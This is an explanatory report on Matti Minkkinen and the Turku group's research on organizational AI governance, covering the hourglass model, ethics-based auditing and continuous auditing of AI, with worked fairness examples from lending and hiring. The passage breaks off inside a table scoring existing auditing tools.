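# Matti Minkkinen on AI auditing and continuous assurance for responsible AI

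## Who Minkkinen is and which problem of AI governance he works on

Matti Minkkinen is a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland. He studies how organizations can keep their use of artificial intelligence (AI) within the law and the ethical norms of their society, and how outsiders might check that they do. He trained in futures studies, which examines how people imagine the future and act on what they imagine, and did his doctorate on privacy in Europe. He has written nearly all of his work on AI with colleagues, most often Matti Mäntymäki of Turku School of Economics, so the positions below belong to a group more than to one person.

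*Responsible AI*, in this literature, means designing, building and using AI in line with the law and with ethical and social norms. *Organizational AI governance* is the rules, practices, processes and tools that keep an organization's use of AI in line with its own aims, the law and its ethical principles. *AI auditing* means assessing an AI system, or the organization using it, against set criteria; it does not refer here to using AI to conduct audits. The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the Union adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans some uses outright and sets extensive duties for "high-risk" systems.

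Much of the group's work starts from the *translation problem*, the difficulty of turning abstract ethical principles into working requirements and checks. In *AI governance*, a 2023 review of the research, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues cite a count of more than 80 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents. They observe that such principles deal with the "what" of AI ethics and neglect the "how". For example, a lender that has promised fairness still has to decide which groups of applicants to compare, how large a gap in refusals it will accept, and who has to act when the gap grows.

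### From privacy futures to AI

Minkkinen studied sociology at the London School of Economics and European thought at University College London, then returned to Finland and took up futures studies. In the preface to his doctoral dissertation, *A breathless race for breathing space*, Minkkinen (2020) recalls that he was never fully convinced that academics in the field should produce forecasts or polish scenario techniques. He preferred critical futures studies, which examines where ideas about the future come from and whom they serve.

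His two main methods are scenarios and causal layered analysis. Scenarios are detailed accounts of several futures that could follow from the present. Causal layered analysis examines a public issue in four layers, from the surface down: the headlines, their social and economic causes, the worldviews that make those causes seem natural, and the underlying myths and metaphors. Minkkinen (2013), in *Images of the future of privacy*, used a causal layered approach to study how non-experts pictured privacy up to 2050. Minkkinen (2015), in *Futures of privacy protection*, objected that earlier privacy scenarios concentrated on large trends and technological forecasts and left their causal claims implicit. He offered a framework for building scenarios around changes in institutions.

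In his dissertation, Minkkinen applied this thinking to the reform of EU data protection law that produced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He treated privacy protection as a social institution and argued that privacy rules, by restraining surveillance, leave people room for creativity, imagination and agency, which is the "breathing space" of the title. To study how such an institution changes, he devised a four-step procedure. The researcher sets out the historical context, collects the storylines that actors tell about the future, looks for the deeper imaginaries behind those storylines, and identifies latent possibilities that nobody has taken up. In the European debate he found two competing imaginaries, one of continued growth and one of tragic loss, with EU decision-makers steering between them. He also found that privacy advocates faced a trade-off between pressing for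 more regulation of surveillance practices and trying to tame the roots of surveillance.

Minkkinen's later work on AI closely resembles his dissertation work. The GDPR was still uncertain and under negotiation when he began the dissertation, and so was the AI Act when he turned to AI. He has continued to study how people negotiate uncertain futures, for example in research with colleagues on "expectation work", the deliberate shaping of shared expectations about a technology. The University of Turku's *Matti Minkkinen* profile lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in information systems science and docent (a Finnish academic title) at Turku School of Economics.

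### The AIGA project

Minkkinen's AI work developed in the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) project, which ran from 2020 to 2022 with Mäntymäki as principal investigator. Sources differ on the project's funding. Teivainen (2020), in *Funding for Turku-based project to foster trust in AI*, reported that Business Finland, a public funding agency, had granted the consortium 4.5 million euros for two years. The announcement from the host institution, the University of Turku's *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, gives about 4.5 million as the consortium's total budget and names Business Finland as its main funder, which suggests that the agency granted less than that. The university's project description, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, puts the total at about 4.25 million.

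The partners included the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration and several Finnish technology and consulting firms, including Solita, Siili Solutions and DAIN Studios. They aimed to develop, together with the companies, governance practices that organizations could use. They also wanted to find out how to sell these practices as products or services, and what kind of business ecosystem could form around AI governance and auditing. Auditability is central to the project description, which defines it as keeping a sufficient record of an algorithm's steps and communicating them in a form the people involved can understand.

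Minkkinen was a senior researcher on the project. In the University of Turku's feature article *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022), published in the project's last year, he described the search for ways to build responsible AI into companies' business models and rejected the idea that fairness and profit are opposites. By then, the researchers had written instructions for monitoring AI systems and described practical measures for companies that develop them. They had tried these tools with the bank OP Financial Group and the Tax Administration, but the article gives no results from the trials.

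The best-known academic output is the hourglass model, a layered scheme for governing AI inside an organization, which Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. Other papers from that year, listed in the University of Turku's *Matti Minkkinen* publication list, deal with continuous auditing of AI and with investors' assessments of companies. Minkkinen was also first author, with the consortium, of the project's closing roadmap for organizations. *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) lists six drivers of change, including standardization, the automation of governance and pressure from stakeholders.

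Some of the work continued after the funding ended. Tietoevry (2023), a software company, described a project on AI for bank lending in which the University of Turku develops tools for responsible AI and Aalto University handles the transparency and explainability of the models. According to EUSAir's *University of Turku (UTU)*, a Turku School of Economics team contributes to the legal requirements work of another project. Outside the group, Burns, Edelberg and colleagues explored in *AI Governance* whether an "AIGA framework" could help DYNAMO, a cyber-resilience platform, comply with the AI Act. Minkkinen's later papers, all co-written, include a review of ethics-based auditing and studies of generative AI.

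### The "easy" and "hard" problems

All of this concerns what happens inside organizations and in the market around them. Many people who worry about AI have larger concerns. In *Discerning Between the “easy” and “Hard” Problems of AI Governance*, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023) explain how the two kinds of concern relate. The labels "easy" and "hard" are metaphors, and will remind some readers of the philosopher David Chalmers's easy and hard problems of consciousness.

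The easy problem is how an organization's design, development and use of AI can align with laws, values and norms. The 2022 feature article recounts a Finnish case in which a company refused a man credit in 2015. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the company's AI-based method because the method discriminated by native language and gender, among other things. The company would have granted the credit if the applicant had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish instead of Finnish. The system broke an existing norm, and the company could have found the fault by testing its own model.

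The hard problem concerns AI as a general-purpose technology that transforms organizations and whole societies. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki do not think anyone can solve it in the ordinary sense. They describe it as sensemaking, a continuing effort to understand a change as it happens, in which each partial answer may raise new questions. The legal scholar Mika Viljanen, a colleague on AIGA, gave an example in the same feature article. As data about people's health and genetic dispositions accumulate, predictions become more specific to each individual, and in his view "we already know too much to avoid discrimination". No single lender or insurer can settle how much a society should want to know about each person's risks.

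Minkkinen and Mäntymäki give two reasons for working on the easy problem anyway. The first is that organizations can solve it, at least provisionally, by dealing with bias, harm and transparency. This is a sound reason, but the task is harder than "easy" suggests, because it includes the whole translation problem. Norms also conflict, as in Viljanen's imagined choice between an intelligible diagnostic system that catches 90 percent of cases and an unintelligible one that catches 98 percent. A hospital that has promised both transparency and good care has to choose between the two systems, whatever governance process it uses.

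The second, more ambitious reason is that solving the easy problem helps with the hard one, because responsible practices in organizations "create virtuous rather than vicious cycles". If that is right, the choice between the two problems is less painful than the one privacy advocates faced in Minkkinen's dissertation, since work on the easy problem also contributes to solving the hard one. But the paper reaches its position through what it calls dialectic theory synthesis, which means working through opposing bodies of theory to arrive at a joint account. This method can make a mechanism plausible, but showing that the mechanism operates requires observing organizations and what happens around them. The group's own literature review shows roughly how much of that research existed.

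### What the research had established

Birkstedt and colleagues searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and the ACM Digital Library) for articles from 2010 to 2021. They chose their search terms after reading 300 Google Scholar results and consulting two experts, and they excluded medical databases and hard law (binding legislation). The searches produced 1,071 articles. Two authors screened these independently, with a third to settle disputes, and kept 82. Following citations backwards and forwards added 15 more. They then scored the 97 papers on five quality criteria and kept the 68 that scored at least 5 out of 10. One criterion rewarded citations, which works against recent papers in a young field. The effect was small, however, because under the scoring rules this criterion could decide the outcome only for a paper that met exactly two of the other four.

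Of the 68 papers, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and three were empirical. Few of them defined AI governance at all, and the existing definitions ranged from international policy to the alignment of AI systems with human values. The reviewers sorted the material into four themes, and found a gap in knowledge alongside each:

| Theme | What the papers discuss | What was missing |
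|---|---|---|
| Technology | Data, algorithms and whole AI systems; opacity and bias | How organizations implement governance, especially in system design |
| Stakeholders and context | Who builds, uses and oversees AI; the concentration of expertise in large technology companies | Attention to culture, politics and unequal power |
| Regulation | Mainly soft rules such as standards and ethical principles | Knowledge of whether principles and regulation work |
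| Processes | Oversight, auditing and impact assessment | How organizations run these processes, and who is responsible |

The regulation gap is the most awkward for anyone who hopes to govern AI by principles. AI ethics has borrowed heavily from medical ethics, but the reviewers cite critics who say AI development lacks medicine's long professional history, its duties towards the people it serves, and its tested methods for putting guidelines into practice. The reviewers also report the charge of "ethics washing", that companies publish principles instead of changing what they do, and find that empirical studies of whether AI ethics is effective are largely missing.

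They propose that each organization set up an AI oversight unit, comparable to the data protection officer that the GDPR requires, but concede that such review boards can lack transparency and representativeness. They took their working definition of AI governance from outside the sample, using an earlier paper by members of the same group, and noted that it closely matched their four themes. The match is only weak evidence for either work because the two share authors.

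### Does solving the easy problem help with the hard one?

The review bears directly on the virtuous-cycle claim because it calls the outcomes of organizational AI governance "largely unexamined". If researchers had hardly measured whether governance changes how an organization's own systems behave, they could not have known its further effects on society. The review's sample ends in 2021, and some empirical work has followed. *Governing artificial intelligence*, a University of Turku dissertation that contains the review, adds interviews with 13 frontrunner organizations and identifies four practices they use to translate principles into action. These findings help with the translation problem, but they come from organizations already ahead of the rest, and interviews about internal practice do not address the hard problem.

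The 2022 feature article includes one story about an AI analysis that may have improved a public service. In 2017 the city of Espoo and the company Tieto used AI to look for possible predictors of which children would later need child welfare services. Staff learned from the experiment that low-threshold child welfare services were not reaching enough of the residents whose mother tongue was neither Finnish nor Swedish. The city developed its services, and the share of children from this group in child welfare centres fell from 45 to 24 percent. The story resembles a virtuous cycle, but even if the changes caused the entire fall, it does not show that governing AI well helps a society to cope with AI.

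The claim is plausible because organizations that document their systems give regulators and researchers something to examine, which helps society learn sooner what the technology is doing. But it is about as plausible that good governance wins trust, which speeds adoption and leaves less time for the sensemaking that the hard problem demands. AIGA's roadmap itself presents trust as a condition for benefiting from AI, and one of the project's aims was to build a market for governance services.

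Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) also offers a structural reason for doubt. It separates direct alignment, whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which includes its effects on everyone else. They argue that social problems typically arise because what is good for one party conflicts with what is good for the group, and better implementation does not remove that conflict. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki's easy problem is wider than direct alignment, since it already includes obedience to society's laws and norms. But Korinek and Balwit hold that social alignment requires both enforcing existing norms and designing new ones. Organizational governance can do a great deal to enforce existing norms. Where no norm yet covers a harm, as with the increasingly fine-grained predictions that trouble Viljanen, an organization can pass every check and still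 add to that harm.

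## How an organization should govern its AI

An organization has to know what its rules cover before it can enforce norms on its AI systems. *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) gives the Turku group's definition of organizational AI governance as "a system" that includes "technological tools" and has to meet the ethical principles "followed by the organization".

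### What the definition includes

The word "system" means that the elements of governance should work together. If a company tests its models for bias but the results never reach the people who approve the models, it has elements of governance but not a system. The definition names technological tools because earlier definitions had left out the software that people use to govern AI, such as programs that detect bias. "Use" means any engagement with AI in the organization's operations, from the first idea for an AI system to its disposal, so a bank has to govern a credit model whether it buys or builds the model.

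Strategy, law and ethics can conflict. For example, a lender's growth plan may favour a model that its own fairness principle rules out. Mäntymäki and colleagues ask organizations to consider such trade-offs carefully, but they do not rank the three. In their paper on the hourglass model, they assume that the organization obeys the law, which leaves managers to weigh strategy against ethics within legal limits.

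Under this definition, an organization has to meet the ethical principles it follows, but it chooses those principles itself, so a company with undemanding principles has little to meet. The definition is loose because one meant for banks, hospitals and small firms alike can hardly specify everyone's ethics. The same paper criticizes a rival definition for aiming at "the highest standards of behavior" without saying what they are. Still, an outsider who hears that a company "has AI governance" learns little until they read its principles. The definition also identifies governance by its purpose rather than its effect, so a set of rules with the right purpose counts as governance even if it changes nothing.

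### AI governance beside corporate, IT and data governance

Corporate governance regulates relations among a company's managers, shareholders and other stakeholders. IT governance sets out who may make which decisions about information technology and who is accountable for them, and data governance does the same for data. Mäntymäki and colleagues place AI governance within both corporate and IT governance because they regard AI systems as IT systems with particular capabilities. AI governance overlaps only partly with data governance, since rules about data cover what goes into and comes out of an AI system but usually not the model itself.

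To avoid duplicating work, an organization that already has a process for approving software should extend it to AI rather than build a second one. It is less clear how much governance still needs to be specific to AI. The paper argues that AI systems need distinct tools for now because they learn and change, though IT governance may eventually absorb those tools. It leaves to later research the question of which decisions about AI are fundamentally new.

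Suppose a customer service employee pastes a complaint into a public chatbot that the employer has never approved, and sends the customer the reply it drafts. Data governance covers the customer's personal details, which have left the company. IT governance covers the unapproved software. AI governance covers whether anyone checked the reply for mistakes, such as an invented refund rule, and who is responsible for them. On the broad reading of "use", this was the organization's use of AI and not only the employee's, because the reply went out in the company's name as part of its ordinary operations. The definition therefore applies even though no manager chose the tool.

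Such cases are probably common. According to Digital Watch's *AI in the workplace raises critical governance and shadow use challenges*, nearly half of the professionals in a University of Melbourne and KPMG study admitted to misusing AI at work, though some of that misuse may have involved approved tools.

In *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use* (2025), Pervez, Minkkinen and colleagues examine what leads professionals to use generative AI and whether governance affects that use. They draw on institutional theory, which distinguishes three kinds of outside pressure: coercive pressure from laws and other binding demands, normative pressure from professional expectations, and mimetic pressure to copy others. They propose that these pressures affect use both directly and through governance practices such as ethical safeguards and the monitoring of use.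 Their framework is conceptual, so it offers hypotheses about workplace use but does not estimate any effect.

Pervez and colleagues' framework includes two possible roles for governance, which call for different statistical tests. If governance is a mediator, as the title says, pressure leads a company to adopt rules, and the rules change what employees do. Pervez and colleagues also propose that governance strengthens or weakens the effect of pressure, which would make it a moderator. In that case, employees at two companies under the same pressure from competitors could respond differently because only one company had clear rules.

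### The hourglass model

The definition gives no instructions. For those, Mäntymäki and colleagues proposed the hourglass model, which has three layers.

The top layer is the environment, which places demands on the organization that it cannot directly control. Roughly from most to least binding, these are laws, ethical principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. In the middle layer, the organization decides what it wants from AI and provides the staff and training for it (strategic alignment). It also states its ethical principles and how much risk it will tolerate (value alignment). Ethical questions rarely have clear-cut answers, so without a statement on risk, each development team would have to guess what management finds acceptable. The bottom layer is the individual AI system, where designers and developers do most of the work.

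Demands run down through the organization like sand through the neck of an hourglass. The image fits only part of the model, because information also has to travel up so that managers keep an overview of all their systems, and organizations try to influence regulators and stakeholders in turn. Some legal duties, such as documentation, also apply directly to the AI system. Still, the image conveys the main point, that principles become working practice only when people in the organization translate them.

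At the bottom layer the model has eight components, which an appendix breaks down into 67 numbered tasks. They follow the life cycle of an AI system, in stages that come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

| Component | Planning and design | Building and data preparation | Verification and validation | Operation and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (T1–T16) | Repository and ID; pre-design; use case; users; operating environment | Architecture; deployment and operational metrics; design of version control, monitoring and health checks | Verification and validation; approval | Version control; performance monitoring; health checks |
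| Algorithms (T17–T30) | ID; pre-design; use case | Technical environment; deployment and operational metrics; design of version control, monitoring and health checks | Verification and validation; approval | Version control; performance monitoring; health checks |
| Data operations (T31–T39) | Sourcing; ontologies, inferences and proxies | Pre-processing; quality assurance | Quality metrics; design of monitoring and health checks | Quality monitoring; health checks |
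| Risk and impacts (T40–T48) | Pre-assessment of harms; algorithm risk; health, safety and fundamental rights; non-discrimination; impact minimization | – | Impact metrics; design of monitoring | Impact monitoring; health check |
| Transparency, explainability, contestability (T49–T53) | Stakeholders' expectations; design | – | Design of monitoring | Monitoring; health checks |
| Accountability and ownership (T54–T56) | Head of AI; AI system owner; algorithm owner | – | – | – |
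| Development and operations (T57–T59) | – | Development workflows; operating workflows; integration with other governance | – | – |
| Compliance (T60–T67) | Regulatory canvassing; analysis of legal risks and constraints; design review | – | Design of monitoring and health checks; compliance assessment | Monitoring; health checks |

A "health check" is a periodic review of the whole arrangement, in addition to routine monitoring. Forty of the 67 tasks come before verification. This is sensible because a company needs to choose its metrics before it can verify anything against them.

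An organization's first task is to keep a repository of every AI system it develops, operates, uses or has retired, but an employee who quietly uses an unapproved chatbot will not register it. Without an entry, the chatbot has no owner, and the owner is responsible for most of the other tasks. Mäntymäki and colleagues tell organizations to identify all their systems but do not explain how to find unreported ones.

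### From equality law to a hiring tool

The framework suits a system that the organization knows about. Suppose a Finnish company wants software to rank job applicants. Finnish equality law, which the appendix uses as its example, forbids treating people less favourably because of their age, language, religion, disability or other personal characteristics. A rule that appears neutral can also discriminate. Treating people differently may be lawful if legislation requires it, or if it serves an acceptable aim by proportionate means.

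The company first names an AI system owner (T55), who needs enough knowledge to judge the risks and enough authority to act on them. The owner has someone identify the relevant laws (T60), and the legal department analyses how they affect the design (T61). The owner and the developers then look for data that could stand in for a protected characteristic (T32), such as year of graduation, which reveals an applicant's age.

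The owner then makes sure the company carries out and documents the non-discrimination assurance (T43), with lawyers involved in both designing and conducting it. Because machine learning models are often hard to explain, the company may have to run the tool on real data and examine the results. Suppose it tries the tool on 600 past applications. The tool recommends an interview for 120 of the 400 applicants under 50 (30 percent) and for 30 of the 200 older ones (15 percent). The developers can remove the year of graduation and run the test again to see whether the gap shrinks. If a gap remains, the lawyers have to consider whether the company can justify it.

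The documents go into the repository. Before release, the legal department writes a compliance assessment (T65), and the owner reviews the file and decides whether to approve the system (T13). After release, the company tracks the tool's impact against alarm thresholds (T46 and T47) and reviews it at intervals (T48).

This procedure improves on a bare promise of fairness, because there is now a person to ask, a test to repeat and a file to inspect. But the 67 tasks leave each company to decide which measure of fairness to use and whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable. Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework "value-agnostic", although they also designed it to support the values of transparency, accountability, fairness and non-maleficence.

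There are two smaller problems. First, the non-discrimination task sits in the planning and design stage, so a company that followed the stages literally would do it before the tool had any outputs to test. Second, the owner both answers for the tool and approves it. Lawyers take part, but the tasks give them no veto, so a manager who badly wanted the tool could complete every step and release it with the gap in place.

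### How the researchers built it, and what engineers do

In *Designing an AI governance framework*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2023) explain how to develop such a framework. They used design science, a method in which researchers build something to solve a practical problem and justify its design. Starting from premises in earlier research and working with industry in a joint project, they derived seven meta-requirements, which apply to AI governance frameworks in general rather than to any single AI system. They stress that a framework has to reflect the characteristics of AI, the contexts in which it is used and the different sources of requirements.

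Mäntymäki and colleagues drew on research into AI ethics, IT governance and software life cycles to build the hourglass. They then developed the system-level components with practitioners over several rounds and checked each element against the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. A company that wants to rely on the list for compliance therefore has to compare it with the law as adopted.

All this is a fair reason to think the list is comprehensive. Interviews give some idea of whether engineers work in anything like this way. For *AI Governance in the System Development Life Cycle*, Laato, Birkstedt and colleagues (2022) interviewed professionals in AI and software development and grouped their coded answers into 20 governance concepts. They assigned the concepts to design, development and operation, and found that some belonged to more than one stage. They also concluded that governance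 needs vary between projects because each project is unique, which is in some tension with a standard list of tasks.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Software engineering for responsible AI*, report from interviews with 21 scientists and engineers that teams often assessed ethical risk once, at one step of development, and then forgot about it. If that is typical, the repeated monitoring and health checks in the hourglass model address an actual failing, and many companies would have to change their habits considerably to follow the model.

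*From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI* (Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki, 2021), which draws on another set of expert interviews, found that organizations put principles into practice through governance, design and development, competence and knowledge building, and communication with stakeholders. The 67 tasks give little attention to competence. The organizational layer includes staff training, but no task covers it, even though system owners need to be able to interpret a bias test to do their job well.

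Organizations also differ in how willing they are to govern their AI. The University of Turku dissertation *Governing artificial intelligence* also examines organizations that provide AI-assisted services in high-risk domains, and distinguishes four approaches to governance: differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested. A disinterested organization is unlikely to start on 67 tasks, even if they are good ones. Seven factors shape the approach, including regulation, customer expectations, the number of AI systems and the maturity of the organization's technology and processes.

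### What changes with generative AI

A chatbot produces text for almost any purpose, whereas a hiring tool makes one kind of decision. In *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2025) asked which established ethical principles carry over to generative AI and which new ones have appeared. For a scoping review, which maps what a body of literature contains, they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar and kept 27 articles that list ethical principles or issues for generative AI. They sorted these principles and issues under eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI ethics guidelines in 2019, and made new categories for whatever did not fit.

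All eleven principles still apply, but some receive more attention and others less. Privacy and non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) receive more. Laine and colleagues explain that nobody can test a general-purpose system for every foreseeable use, and that users can keep trying to extract private data with inventive prompts. Sustainability also receives more attention because of the energy these models consume. Transparency receives less, perhaps because the models come from large technology companies and outsiders cannot inspect them, but Laine and colleagues still consider it important.

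They propose six new principles:

- **Respect for intellectual property**: protecting creators' rights over their work, including work in training data.
- **Truthfulness**: representing facts accurately, when models can produce plausible falsehoods.
- **Robustness**: performing consistently, even with unexpected inputs.
- **Recognition of malicious uses**: guarding against manipulation, impersonation and toxic content.
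- **Sociocultural responsibility**: attending to effects on jobs, democracy, culture and power.
- **Human-centric design**: putting users' needs and well-being first, which includes the danger that they trust a humanlike system too much.

"New" here means newly prominent. Laine and colleagues point out that an article on information ethics had already treated property and accuracy as central issues in 1986. The number six also depends on how one sorts the issues. Intentional misuse appears under the old principle of non-maleficence and malicious use under a new one, and overreliance appears under both trust and human-centric design. The University of Stuttgart's *New Publication Mapping the ethics of generative AI* describes another scoping review of the field, which found 378 issues in 19 areas. Such counts depend more on how finely a review divides its categories than on how many problems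 there are. The problems that journal articles mention most often are also not necessarily the ones that do the most harm.

Laine and colleagues list seventeen principles, which are bound to conflict. They suggest three "meta-principles" for handling this: ranking the principles so that the fundamental ones stand out, examining each conflicting pair (such as transparency and privacy) to see what the conflict consists of, and continuing to monitor the fundamental ones as systems and uses change. They do not supply the ranking, which a company would find the hardest part. Their list also assumes that the most critical issues will have emerged in the first years of mainstream use, which is difficult to reconcile with their own remark that many issues have yet to come to light.

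The main difficulty in applying the hourglass model is that many of its tasks depend on knowing what a system is for, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose. A company can get around this by registering each use separately. If the entry is "drafting replies to complaints" rather than "chatbot", its owner can test it, for example by checking whether the replies state the refund rules correctly.

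### Evidence that the model improves outcomes

Mäntymäki and colleagues report that they tested the hourglass model with a large Finnish financial company, but they give no results, such as a comparison of the company's systems before and after or a count of the faults the model helped to find. They present the paper as an overview that needs further work before organizations can apply it, and they call for case studies of how organizations govern AI in practice. It is reasonable to hope that the model makes AI systems fairer or safer, but they have published no figures to support this.

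Useful evidence would have to come from outside the paperwork. Researchers could measure the gap in interview rates, the number of faults that teams catch before release, or the time they take to correct one. Simply comparing adopters with other companies would mislead, because several factors in the Turku dissertation, such as regulation and mature processes, could lead a company both to adopt the model and to have fewer failures anyway. A better test would be to introduce the model in one division of a company before the others and compare them.

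MIT CISR, an information systems research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2026 that organizations applying traditional governance to generative AI swing between uncontrolled risk and paralysis. This criticism also applies to the hourglass model, although the model was not its target. A list of 67 tasks could well cause paralysis, and employees who cannot get a tool approved may use an unapproved one instead.

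The framework partly limits the work it requires. It calls for a full review of health, safety and fundamental rights only if an early assessment finds that the system is likely to have more than negligible effects on people, and Mäntymäki and colleagues want organizations to reuse their existing governance. But even a harmless system still needs a repository entry, an owner, metrics and regular reviews. The definition paper explicitly aims to include smaller organizations, but neither it nor the hourglass paper sets out which tasks a firm with ten employees and one chatbot could leave out.

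## Auditing AI systems continuously, and what the EU AI Act requires

A company that follows the hourglass model monitors its own AI systems and decides whether they are good enough. An audit also judges the systems against set criteria. Internal auditors can use the company's own information about a system, while external auditors typically have only public information and the system's outputs.

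### What audits check, and for whom

*Ethics-based auditing* is a structured check of whether a system or organization behaves consistently with relevant principles or norms. In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) searched four databases to find out which principles researchers in this field discuss. They screened the 3,331 records they found down to 110 studies and added 30 from reference lists. Of these 140, they kept the 93 that discussed in some depth at least one principle or requirement from the EU expert group's guidelines on trustworthy AI. All 93 appeared before March 2022.

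| Principle | Studies that discuss it (of 93) |
|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 83 |
| Transparency | 54 |
| Non-maleficence | 41 |
| Responsibility | 39 |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Beneficence | 20 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 13 |
| Sustainability, dignity, solidarity | 0 |

The counts in the paper's section headings for the top four principles differ from these figures by one, which does not affect the ranking. The method partly explains the size of fairness's lead, because the reviewers matched 17 terms to fairness (including "access" and "consistency") and only one to dignity. But the word "fairness" alone appears in 68 studies, so it would come first anyway.

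Researchers agree much less on what fairness means. The review includes one estimate that there are 21 or more mathematical definitions. Group fairness requires similar outcomes for different groups, and individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. A lender that approves equal shares of men and women can still treat two applicants with the same finances differently, so it could pass an audit of group fairness and fail an audit of individual fairness.

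Auditors examine whether an AI system protects privacy, but privacy rules can also make auditing harder. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups alike, an auditor needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the company may not be allowed to collect.

The reviewers also recorded whom each study addressed. Developers and deployers were the most common audience (31 studies), followed by the wider public (30), researchers (25), auditors (23), users of AI systems (17) and regulators (16). The studies offer these groups guidance, tools, and a better awareness of what AI systems do. These counts show whom researchers hoped to help, but they are little evidence of whether anyone benefited.

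Mökander (2023) provides more direct evidence in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. He observed the drug company AstraZeneca, which funded his doctorate, for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. He concluded that such audits have significant limitations but can help organizations identify and reduce some ethical risks. He also warned that, without established good practice, claims that a system has passed an audit may give a false sense of security.

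### Why one audit is not enough

Even a good audit describes a system only as it was when audited. Suppose a bank allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between two groups' loan approval rates. In January, an auditor finds that the bank's model approves 60 percent of group A and 57 percent of group B, and passes it. The bank retrains the model every month on new repayment data. Group A's rate stays at 60 percent, but group B's falls by one point a month. The gap exceeds the limit in April and reaches 14 points in December, before the next annual audit. If 1,000 people from group B apply each month, the bank has refused about 450 more of them by the end of December than its limit allowed.

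A monthly check could catch this much sooner, but it would also raise false alarms. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance typically moves the measured gap about 2 points away from its true value. A model with a true gap of 3 points would therefore appear to break the limit nearly one month in five. The bank would have to decide how many months over the limit count as a failure.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that periodic audits are poorly suited to adaptive AI systems, because a system can comply at one point and stop complying later. They add that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. For those, an audit after each update may be enough, as long as the people the model assesses do not change much either.

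### What continuous auditing means

Minkkinen and colleagues propose *continuous auditing of AI* (CAAI). They define it as a near-real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. The definition covers only the technical part of auditing, and human auditors direct that part and interpret its results.

Continuous auditing comes from accounting. Groomer and Murthy introduced it in 1989 with an audit module embedded in database applications, and Vasarhelyi and Halper applied a monitoring layer for auditors in 1991. Auditors had traditionally examined business activities in cycles, after the event. A continuous system compares activities with predetermined criteria as soon as possible and reports exceptions, such as an invoice that matches no purchase order. Minkkinen and colleagues point out that these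 systems are organized around accounting processes and need adapting for AI. One difficulty is that unfair lending, unlike an incorrect invoice, usually shows only across many decisions.

The definition of ethics-based auditing refers to "principles or norms". Minkkinen and colleagues left "principles" out of their definition of CAAI because people have to turn a principle into norms and standards before a system can continuously audit against it. For example, software can check whether a gap exceeds 5 points, but not whether a bank treats applicants fairly. CAAI therefore starts only after someone has translated the principle, whether well or badly.

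The choice of standard can matter more than the frequency of the checks. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools use the US "four-fifths" rule for employment, which does not suit other countries. Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the invented bank used this rule, its alarm would go off in November instead of April.

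### Auditing, monitoring and assurance

Software can monitor an AI system without auditing it. For example, a developer's drift alarm goes off automatically, and in close to real time, when new data no longer resembles the data used to train the model. But it compares the system with its own past rather than with a norm, and it alerts engineers, so it is a monitoring tool. Auditors may still find its records useful.

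A fairness dashboard that only displays the approval rates of two groups provides evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the gap is acceptable. If the software applies the 5-point limit itself and promptly reports each breach to the auditors, it fits the definition of CAAI. An automated yearly check against the same limit is also an audit, but it is not continuous and would have left the bank's problem undetected for nine months.

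*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets stated criteria, given to someone who relies on it. Even a perfect CAAI system would give a loan applicant little assurance if the bank chose the limit, ran the software and kept the reports. Minkkinen and colleagues expect CAAI to be most relevant to internal audit because it needs continuous access to the AI system, though they think the roles of internal and external auditors may change. For now, CAAI is likely to give more assurance to managers than to people outside the organization.

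### Scoring the existing tools

Minkkinen and colleagues also assessed whether existing AI auditing tools and frameworks were suitable for CAAI. They gave each one a point for every criterion it met out of six: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, predetermined criteria, and a link to legal requirements. A score of 5 or 6 meant high suitability, 3 or 4 medium, and 0 to 2 low or uncertain.

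In their text, they count 7, 10 and 18 items in these bands, but their table of scores lists 8, 11 and 19, for a total of 38 instead of 35. They may not have updated the text after late additions, since they count one tool in the top band and then describe two. The table also gives a World Economic Forum framework for facial recognition 3 points although it meets four criteria, but correcting the score would not change its band.

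A bigger problem is that all six criteria count equally, although Minkkinen and colleagues call only automation, real-time operation and repetition essential to continuous auditing and say that the other three also belong to traditional audits. Pasquier and colleagues' system for tracking information flows in cloud computing and Lee and colleagues' risk management framework both rank high without regular repetition. Sulaimon and colleagues' control loop for detecting bias and CERTIFAI, a tool by Sharma and colleagues for testing models with counterfactual examples, have all three essential features but rank only medium. Z-Inspection, a process by Zicari and colleagues for assessing trustworthiness, has none of the three and also ranks medium.

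| Item | Real time | Repeated | Automated | Other criteria met | Score and band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquier and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | 5, high |
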